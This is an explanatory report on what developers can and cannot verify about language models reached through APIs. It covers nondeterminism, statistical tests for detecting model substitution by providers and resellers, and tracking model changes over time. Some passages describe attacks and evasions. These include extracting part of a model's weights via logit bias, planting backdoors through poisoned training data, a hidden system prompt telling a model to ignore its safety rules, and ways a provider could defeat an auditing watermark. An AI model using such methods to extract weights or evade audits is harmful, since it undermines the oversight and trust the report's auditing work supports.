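# Security risks of language models reached only through an API

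## What can a developer see of a hosted model, and what stays hidden?

A hosted model is a language model that runs on someone else's computers. Other firms' software exchanges text with it over a network through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. Many products that answer customers, write code or summarise documents use hosted models, because the makers of the strongest models do not offer them for download and the largest downloadable ones need expensive hardware. The firm that builds such a product, the developer, has to take a good deal on trust, because it sees only the model's answers and the name on an invoice, and cannot inspect the machine that produced the answers.

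### The path of a request

Suppose a firm sells an assistant that drafts replies to complaints. For each complaint, the firm's software sends a request. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a typical format. The request names a model, carries a list of messages and may add settings. One message, the system prompt (which OpenAI now calls a developer message), holds the developer's standing instructions, such as a rule never to promise a refund. Another message holds the complaint. The reply contains the generated text, the reason generation stopped, a count of the text processed, and a model name. The server fills in that name as a string, and nothing guarantees that it identifies the model that generated the text.

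The request may go first to a router, a company that forwards requests to many providers. Routers also translate requests between formats and can lose information in the process. Until 22 June 2026, a router called OpenRouter ignored a setting developers could use to ask recent Claude models for more or less reasoning effort. It then began passing the setting on to Anthropic, which makes the models. After that change, the same request to the same model could get a different kind of answer.

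The provider runs the model on its machines but may not have made it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms alongside Anthropic's own API as places to use Fable 5.1. Providers also run other software around the model. Fable 5.1 comes with safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, and a developer can have declined requests sent to another model. An answer can therefore legitimately come from a model other than the one first requested.

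The model maker trains the model that the provider hosts, using data from publishers, people who write web pages, and contractors who write example answers. These data suppliers never handle the developer's request, but they have already influenced the model, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are.

Part of the model's output is hidden too. Recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a developer gets either a summary of this reasoning or, by default, an empty field. On newer models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic encrypts the reasoning and accepts it back only from the account that produced it or a linked one.

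### How a model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them. From the weights and the tokens so far, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

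It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token.

Some APIs return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. In a sample reply that OpenAI gives, the first token is "Hello", with a log probability of −0.317 (73%), and the second most likely is "Hi", with −1.319 (27%). If those are the values at temperature 1, lowering it to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, and the split becomes roughly 88 to 12. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Log probabilities are useful to anyone checking a model because they show how close the alternatives were to the chosen token, which the text alone doesn't show.

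Quantisation means storing the weights at lower precision. A model with 405 billion weights fills about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version needs fewer machines and often runs faster. Rounding the weights changes every output probability slightly but leaves most of the model's ability intact. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists undisclosed quantisation as one way a provider could save money while charging for the full model.

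### Why the same request can get different answers

Identical requests often get different answers, even under greedy decoding, which uses no random sampling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

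The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses its order of additions to suit the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' requests can therefore shift the last digits of a score. When two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may change too. No text leaks from one customer to another. When the engineers fixed the order of additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the model slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the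 fix.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching by running a small model on the same sequences twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at all 32,640 steps. The batch changed the leading token at 62 of them, or about one in 500, so a reply of a few pages could easily contain a change. The top two scores were within 0.05 of each other at all 62 steps. The effect also depended heavily on number format and varied with input length. In a run on one type of chip, batching changed 320 tokens in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 45 in another 16-bit format, and none at 32 bits. With sequences of 512 tokens, the model was perfectly repeatable at every batch size they tried, but with 384 it was not, so a developer who tests with prompts of a single length could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

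*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that numerical nondeterminism affects models more when they reason at length, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. Log probabilities also vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

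Providers are removing the temperature setting from their strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Developers using Anthropic's model on Amazon's cloud must set the temperature to 1 or omit it (AWS, *Claude Fable 5*). A router may drop the setting without returning an error (OpenRouter, *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*). OpenAI has also deprecated the seed field, which it used to make a best effort at repeatable answers, and the fingerprint field, which signalled changes to its servers. Anyone testing these models from outside has to work with random samples.

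### Three kinds of access

The standard terms come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, a person can send chosen inputs to a model and study the outputs. With white-box access, they can inspect the model's weights and internal computations and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was made and is used, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. An API that returns log probabilities gives more than black-box access but less than white-box access. Both Casper et al. and Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call such partial access grey-box.

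Casper and colleagues point out that a tester with only black-box access also cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. A safe answer might come from a safe model or from an unsafe one with an effective filter.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, has white-box access to it. A developer who rents the same model from a provider has only black-box access, because the developer can't see which file the provider loaded. The developer can still compare the provider's outputs with those of the published copy, but the comparison is inexact. Cai and colleagues ran two small open-weight models on their own machines and compared the outputs with those of several API services, using greedy decoding on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly, which the researchers attributed to differences in hardware and software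 rather than to cheating by the providers.

### Six claims, and who might get them wrong

A developer might want to check six claims about a hosted model. How thoroughly the developer can check them depends on what the API returns and how much the provider helps.

| Claim | Plain text API | API with log probabilities | Cooperating provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named model answered | Can expose a very different model; weak against a quantised copy | Much finer comparison, if the developer has a trusted copy | Can offer attestation, a signed hardware statement of what it loaded |
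| The model has not changed | Shows large shifts on repeated prompts | Shows small shifts | Can fix versions and announce changes |
| The answer arrived unaltered | Almost nothing | Little, since whoever alters the text can alter the numbers | Can sign each answer |
| Prompts stay private | Nothing | Nothing | Can open its storage and logs to an auditor |
| The model hides no harmful behaviour | Can find bad behaviour, cannot rule it out | The same, with better clues | Can allow study of the weights, if it holds them |
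| The training data is as described | Hints at most | Somewhat better hints | Can show records, if it made the model |

Access to the items in the last two rows often depends on the model maker. A provider that hosts another company's model may have no training records to show.

Money is the obvious motive for lying about which model answered. A provider can bill for a large model and run a small one, and a router can do the same before the request reaches the provider. Cai and colleagues also describe an innocent kind of substitution, in which a provider under heavy load sends requests to a less busy variant instead of the model the customer chose.

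Most changes over time are probably routine. OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new version on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, having told customers to expect regular updates. Other changes correct mistakes. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their handling of images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Image tests run before the fix no longer described the system in use. Some changes that developers can detect may be unimportant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) records a case at the provider Chutes in which the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

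Routers handle text in readable form, so they, and anyone who breaks into one, can alter answers. Dropped settings and cut-off replies do similar damage unintentionally. Routers can also keep copies of prompts. Providers often do this openly. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5.1 unless it expressly agrees otherwise. Testing the answers can't reveal whether a company has deleted what it promised to delete or has accidentally left a log running, because neither affects the answers.

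Hidden behaviour can originate earlier, while the model is being made. A maker, a rogue employee or a supplier of poisoned data could plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. Training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody intended. The maker may misrepresent its training data, or repeat its suppliers' mistakes about it in good faith.

### What a statistical test does

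Because a model's answers vary, a developer who suspects that the provider has switched models has to compare many of them. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. For Cai and colleagues, this means the provider is honest, so for every prompt the API's answers follow the same probabilities as the named model's. The developer collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets differ. The developer then shuffles the answers between the sets many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference that large. If that happens in fewer than, say, 5% of shuffles, the developer rejects the null hypothesis. The 5% is the false positive rate, the share of tests that an honest provider will fail, so a developer who ran the test daily would wrongly accuse an honest provider about 18 times a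 year. Cen and Alur liken the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference. It rises with the number of samples and the size of the difference, and passing a test with low power is very weak evidence that the models match. In one simulation by Cai and colleagues, a provider answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model and the rest with the original. The test's power fell to about 5%, no higher than its false positive rate. A failed test doesn't prove that the provider is dishonest, because the null hypothesis is that the probabilities are identical, and different chips or software can change them slightly. Cai and colleagues note that gaps between copies of the same model can be large even at a reputable provider. A developer therefore needs to know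 how much honest providers differ from one another before concluding much from a difference.

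## Can a developer tell which model is answering?

A developer with trusted access to the genuine model can usually tell when a provider is using another model for every request, often for less than a dollar in API charges. Detection is much harder if the provider substitutes another model on only one request in ten, or runs a lightly compressed copy of the right model. If the suspected provider is the company that made the model, the developer usually has nothing to compare its answers with.

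### How a provider could cheat

A provider can save a lot of money by swapping models. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 16 hosted models whose March 2026 prices ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens. A reseller that bills for the most expensive of these and serves the cheapest keeps 99 cents of every dollar it charges for input.

A provider could serve a smaller or quantised model for every request. Cai and colleagues point out that it could also cheat more subtly by sending only a random share of requests to the substitute, so that most answers are genuine. Or it could compare incoming prompts with known test questions and use the genuine model only for those that match.

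In statistical terms, let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the named model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the API gives it. An honest provider has *Q* = *P* for every prompt. A provider that sends a share *q* of requests to another model, with probabilities *A*(*y*|*x*), has

$$Q(y|x) = (1-q)\,P(y|x) + q\,A(y|x)$$

and the developer has to tell *Q* from *P* using samples. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, let *q* depend on the prompt, which covers the provider that behaves well when it recognises a test. On those prompts *q* is zero, and no amount of sampling will help. A good test therefore has to look like ordinary traffic.

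### Names, style and exam scores

Asking a model its name is the weakest check, though it requires only text access. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to several models, 500 times each, in full-precision and 8-bit versions. At best, the replies identified the model's family and developer. When the researchers asked about size or precision, fewer than 5% of replies were right. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name. When the researchers added a system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the check became much less accurate, though a few replies contradicted the instruction.

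Text classifiers are better at detecting crude swaps than subtle ones. A classifier is a small model that learns to recognise another model's style from thousands of examples. Cai and colleagues cite earlier results of about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart, and about 80% at telling larger from smaller models in one series. They trained four kinds of classifier to tell original models from their 8-bit quantised copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Quantisation doesn't seem to change a model's style in a way these classifiers can detect.

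Benchmarks, which are standard sets of exam questions, are similarly poor at distinguishing a model from a close copy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On a harder science test the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%. A much weaker substitute would score noticeably lower, but a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting could blame that, since a high temperature also lowers scores. Benchmark questions are also public, so they are the easiest prompts for a provider to recognise.

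### Comparing distributions of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole spread of answers instead of looking for a telltale feature. The developer sends each of 20 to 25 prompts to the API about ten times, does the same with a trusted copy of the model, and measures the distance between the two sets. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

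$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Here *k* scores how alike two answers are, and each 𝔼 is an average over random pairs. The first term compares the trusted copy's answers with each other, the second does the same for the API's answers, and the third compares answers across the two sets. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple *k* that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

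A prompt might allow only "yes" or "no", with the real model returning "yes" 70% of the time and the API returning it 50% of the time. Two answers from the real model then match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the API match with probability 0.5. An answer from the real model matches one from the API with probability 0.5 as well. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If the models were identical, it would be zero apart from sampling noise, which the developer estimates by shuffling the answers between the two sets and recomputing the MMD.

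In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions (a watermark is a deliberate statistical pattern in the wording). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It caught every swap between different model families and about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) that served Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. The output of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from that of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A badly set decoding parameter can also distort output, so this difference doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

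Random mixing greatly weakens this test. The MMD is a squared distance, so if a provider reroutes a share *q* of requests, the MMD falls to *q*² times its value for a complete swap. At 20%, it falls to a twenty-fifth of that value, which explains why the test was useless when Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from an 8-bit copy. On smaller models, they found the test's power was below 20%, and usually near 5%, even when every answer came from the quantised copy.

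The test can also flag trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that it flagged a Mistral model at one provider in every trial. The provider's software was dropping a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

Their own rank-based uniformity test needs just one API answer per prompt, so the developer can use ordinary questions and never has to repeat one. For each prompt, the developer also generates 100 answers with a trusted local copy. The local model scores every answer by how far down its list of likely next tokens the answer's words tend to fall, which measures how unusual the wording is. The developer then notes where the API's answer ranks among the local ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sides run the same model, the API's answer is as likely to land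 in one place as in another, and over many prompts the ranks spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures any departure from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-\frac{1}{2}}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the *i*th smallest rank, and (*i* − ½)/*n* is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all rerouting shares from zero to 100%. For a 4-bit copy of a Gemma model, the rank test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, both tests scored below 0.1. The rank test was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt that contained instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90. It works only for open-weight models, since the developer has to run a copy, and Zhu and colleagues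 have not tried it against a provider that knows the method.

A more basic weakness of both tests is that they assume the developer knows how the provider has set up the model. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore raised the threshold for an alarm until none of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups would be flagged. Their adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests then had no power to detect rerouting of 10% of 200 requests.

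An alternative test published in October 2026 looks for a few very improbable answers, which can distinguish a substituted model from an honest change of settings. A change of settings tends to make the whole batch of answers slightly more or less probable under the named model, while substitution makes a few answers very improbable and leaves most unaffected. For each answer, the developer adds up the surprisal (negative log probability) of the tokens under a local copy of the named model, subtracts the total expected at temperature *T*, and divides by the standard deviation to get a score. The developer then chooses the *T* that centres the batch's scores on zero and counts the answers that still score above 3.

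With 200 requests, 10% of them rerouted, this test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate stayed below 7% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. The closest substitutes were much harder to detect. When the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, the test detected it 33% of the time on short answers, and 62% with 400 requests. On long answers from that older release, hosted by its own developer, the detection rate never passed 7%, even with a quarter of requests rerouted. Another endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. The test needs a local copy of the model, so it too works only on models with open weights.

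### Log probabilities, and why providers withhold them

Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can offer. The same weights should give almost the same log probabilities, and comparing them takes far fewer replies than comparing sampled words. Suppose a substitute model lowers the probability of a particular first word from 73% to 68%. A single reply with log probabilities would show the drop, provided that ordinary rounding differences are smaller. The developer would need about 500 replies to have an 80% chance of noticing it from the text alone.

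The method still needs a trusted copy for comparison. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by returning genuine log probabilities for prompts it recognises as tests, or by returning none.

Providers have a good reason to stop returning token scores. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary API access could expose part of a model's weights. A language model's last step multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the vocabulary, perhaps 2,000 numbers against 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't vary independently. With enough complete sets of scores, an attacker can work out the length of the internal list and then recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this for two older OpenAI models,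 ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their internal lists have 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

APIs return log probabilities for a few top tokens at most, so researchers obtained the complete sets of scores through a setting called logit bias, which lets a developer raise or lower the score of any token. They raised one token after another into the visible top few and read off each score. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted the setting after this research.

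That also took a tool away from auditors. The length of the internal list depends on the model, and a provider that advertised a large model but served a small one would struggle to fake it. By March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no log probabilities, and none returned more than the top 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now returns none. Returning the top few log probabilities without allowing logit bias would probably be a fair compromise, since it gives an auditor a good deal of information and a thief much less. But a provider that wants to hide a substitution has an obvious reason to refuse.

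### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Most commercial models have no public weights, so a developer can't run a copy. Fang and colleagues' method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), needs only text from the suspect model and from an official API that the developer trusts. It uses questions about obscure facts, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, that one model answers consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number, while others answer differently. Easier questions don't distinguish models because every good model answers them correctly, and the hardest don't because a model's answer changes each time. In a test of four models, the reference model repeated its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

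The developer first asks the official API to propose facts and keeps the ones on which its answers are consistent. The developer then questions the official API again to measure how often it disagrees with its stored answers. Finally, the developer puts the questions to the suspect API, counts the disagreements, and checks whether the official API's own inconsistency could explain that many.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer has 300 questions, and the official API disagrees with itself on 6 of them, or 2%. Six is a small count, so the true rate could be higher. The developer allows for this with a 99% Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the rate at which there would be only a 1% chance of seeing six disagreements or fewer. Here it is 4.8%. The chance that an honest reseller would produce *k* or more disagreements is then at most

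$$\Pr(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{300}\binom{300}{j}\,0.048^{\,j}\,0.952^{\,300-j}$$

This is just above 5% for 21 disagreements and about 3% for 22, so the developer raises the alarm at 22.

Suppose the reseller secretly uses a cheaper model that disagrees with 40% of the stored answers. If it does so for every request, the developer will see about 120 disagreements and can be sure the model was switched. With only 20 questions, the alarm threshold would be 4 disagreements and the cheaper model would produce about 8, so the developer would still catch the switch 98% of the time.

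If the reseller reroutes only 15% of requests, the expected rate of disagreement is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 40% = 7.7%, or about 23 in 300. That is barely over the threshold, so the developer catches the reseller only a little more than 60% of the time. With 600 questions put to both the official API and the reseller, the bound falls to 3.8%, the detection threshold is 32 disagreements, and the expected number is 46. The developer then detects the rerouting about 99% of the time, but needs thirty times as many questions as for a complete swap. If the reseller reroutes 5% of requests, the expected rate is 3.9%, which is below the original 4.8% bound. Asking the reseller more questions would not help in that case unless the developer also asked the official API more.

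The calculations assume one question per request. Fang and colleagues send up to ten together, and a reseller reroutes the whole batch or none of it. They therefore use a different test for mixing, which compares batches over two rounds. In simulations with eight pairs of models, the test reached 95% detection at 15% rerouting for the easiest pair and at 55% for the hardest.

Among 16 models, Fang and colleagues counted 155 complete swaps that could make economic sense, meaning that the substitute was in the same price tier or a lower one. KBF detected all 155 and raised no false alarms in 16 controls that tested a model against itself. A later round with 28 new sets of questions also produced no false alarms. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

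They also ran rival methods on the same models. LLMmap identifies models from their answers to a fixed set of questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, which prompts models for random outputs because each model's attempts are biased in characteristic ways. IRIS uses a pilot run to decide how many requests an audit needs. The last two columns cover five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents.

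| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged under varied settings | Substitutions caught under varied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |

KBF's inventors ran this comparison, and it somewhat favors their method. Model Equality Testing checks for any change in the distribution of answers, including one caused by a new system prompt, so its 29 alarms are false only for a developer who doesn't mind such changes.

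Because of its tolerance, KBF flagged none of nine endpoints that ran quantised versions, so a developer who paid for full precision can't use KBF to check for quantisation. An instruction in the system prompt to give approximate answers caused a false alarm. The stored answers also become outdated when the official model changes. A reseller that recognised the questions could forward them to the genuine model, although Fang and colleagues make this harder by generating new questions and rewording them as ordinary requests.

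### What audits of resellers have found

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints at six reseller platforms with KBF and flagged seven. Six were advertised as Claude models, which were the most expensive in the sample, and the other as GLM-4.7. At one platform, the answers from an endpoint advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored answers 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the official version. None of the endpoints advertised as GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash was flagged. The pattern fits a motive to save money, but Fang and colleagues say only that the flagged endpoints were inconsistent with the official ones, and that finding out why would take other evidence.

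In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to proprietary models, often in countries where the makers don't offer them, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers. They studied three closely, testing eight models at each between September and December 2025.

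Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check with LLMmap, meaning their answers looked more like another model's. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Another three endpoints matched the right model, but only loosely. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

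All three Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed the fingerprint check, so these findings don't show that the resellers had swapped Gemini for a worse model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have been running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. That would not be a substitution, though the customer would still get a much worse product.

A fall in accuracy, or a change in speed or in the distribution of answers, shows that an endpoint differs from the official one but not why. The researchers treat a result as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they call it support, not proof. This caution is justified because at two services, the model offered as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5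 on a mathematics competition. A model that small is unlikely to score so close to GPT-5, so the fingerprint match may well have been wrong.

The reliability of the 45.83% figure depends on LLMmap's error rate, and the two teams measured different rates. Zhang and colleagues tested three honest and three dishonest endpoints that they had built themselves, and found false alarms in 3% of decisions. Fang and colleagues used a different set of models and their own configuration, and found false alarms at 5 of 16 honest endpoints. If the second figure is closer to the truth for these services, several of the 11 failures could be mistakes. The MedQA result doesn't depend on fingerprints, and it is more alarming for anyone who relied on those answers.

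It is unclear whether paying more helps. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across their 24 endpoints, though one could easily have been missed in such a small sample. Fang and colleagues compared cheaper and more expensive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at seven platforms that sold both. They flagged the cheaper version at five platforms and the more expensive version at one.

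### When the official provider is the suspect

Nearly all of these methods need a trusted reference. The developer can download a reference copy of an open-weight model, or use the maker's own API as the reference for a proprietary model sold through a reseller. If the developer suspects the maker, neither is available. KBF would then take its reference answers from the same API it was testing, so it would find a match.

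It isn't obvious what substitution means when a model's maker also serves it, because a name such as GPT-6 Astra refers to whatever OpenAI serves under it. A developer could only complain that OpenAI now serves something different from what it served before, or from what it tested and advertised. The developer can look for changes over time by repeating the same tests. Comparing platforms also helps a little. Fang and colleagues reached Claude Sonnet 4.6 by five routes through different providers, and all five gave consistent answers. This makes it unlikely that one host is substituting another model, but it wouldn't expose a maker that had supplied the same cheaper model to all of them.

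*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to work around the missing reference with the provider's help. It uses the summaries of reasoning that some providers return alongside answers. An independent auditor gets access to the genuine models once, before they go into service. For each model, the auditor secretly picks about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count these tokens in a published summary and check whether the count fits the model named on the bill, without further access to the provider's machines.

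With the false alarm rate set at 1%, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject. Ordinary text classifiers, given summaries without the watermark, averaged 87% at best. The watermark barely changed the quality of the answers. The main experiments used only small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model.

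A determined provider could also evade the method. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute model trained to imitate marked summaries passed as the genuine one 63% of the time. The provider could also have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and the auditor's count would still be correct. The researchers acknowledge that showing where the answer came from would require a further link between the summary and the answer, such as attestation by trusted hardware.

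## Can a developer tell when the model has changed, and rely on its staying available?

A developer who tests a hosted model in March has no guarantee that the same model will answer in June. If the API returns log probabilities or accepts a temperature of zero, the developer can detect very small changes for a few dollars a year or less. GPT-6 Astra's API does neither, so its customers rely mostly on OpenAI's announcements and on rerunning their own tests. Developers also can't determine by testing a model whether it will still be available next month.

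### How a tested model stops being the model in use

A provider can replace the weights, edit its own system prompt, update the serving software, tighten a safety filter, send requests to another model or retire the model. Almost all of these changes can happen without any change to the developer's code.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, which makes and serves models, has repeatedly changed the weights it serves under an existing model name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists three models served under the name "deepseek-v4-flash" in less than five months: a preview version from 24 April, a retrained version from 31 July, and a model with a new architecture, V4.1 Flash, from 10 September. DeepSeek announced each change, but requests kept working, so a developer who didn't read the log could easily have missed them all.

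DeepSeek planned to do the same with V4 Pro, its previous top model. DeepSeek (2026) told customers that from 14 September all V4 Pro requests would go to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. It argued that the new model was better, faster and cheaper, but some developers objected. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports a complaint from someone who runs education software and has to review content safety again after every upgrade, because each upgrade changes how closely the system follows its safety instructions. *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that DeepSeek gave way on 11 September and kept V4 Pro running at its existing price.

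A changed system prompt can alter a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, people at xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. These incidents involved the chatbot on X, but the same could happen with any API whose provider adds its own system prompt to requests.

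Bugs in the software that serves a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes, so a customer who notices only that answers seem a little worse has almost no chance of finding them. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or time of day, but customers can't check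 that.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately degraded some answers as a safeguard against people using the model to develop competing frontier models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. In it, Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would limit the model's effectiveness by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal computations or slightly altering its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, it apologised and adopted a new policy, recorded on 11 June in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). The API now blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have another model answer instead.

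### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a way to compare a model's current outputs with its earlier ones, so the developer doesn't need a trusted copy of the model. The developer sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually 5 to 20. Such a simple prompt is enough because retraining or quantising a model typically alters all its weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt.

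Rounding and batching make the numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the developer compares averages. Suppose the developer has *N* replies from last week and *N* from this week. For each token *i*, the developer averages the log probability over each week's replies. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the developer fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The distance between the two weeks is the average gap:

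$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

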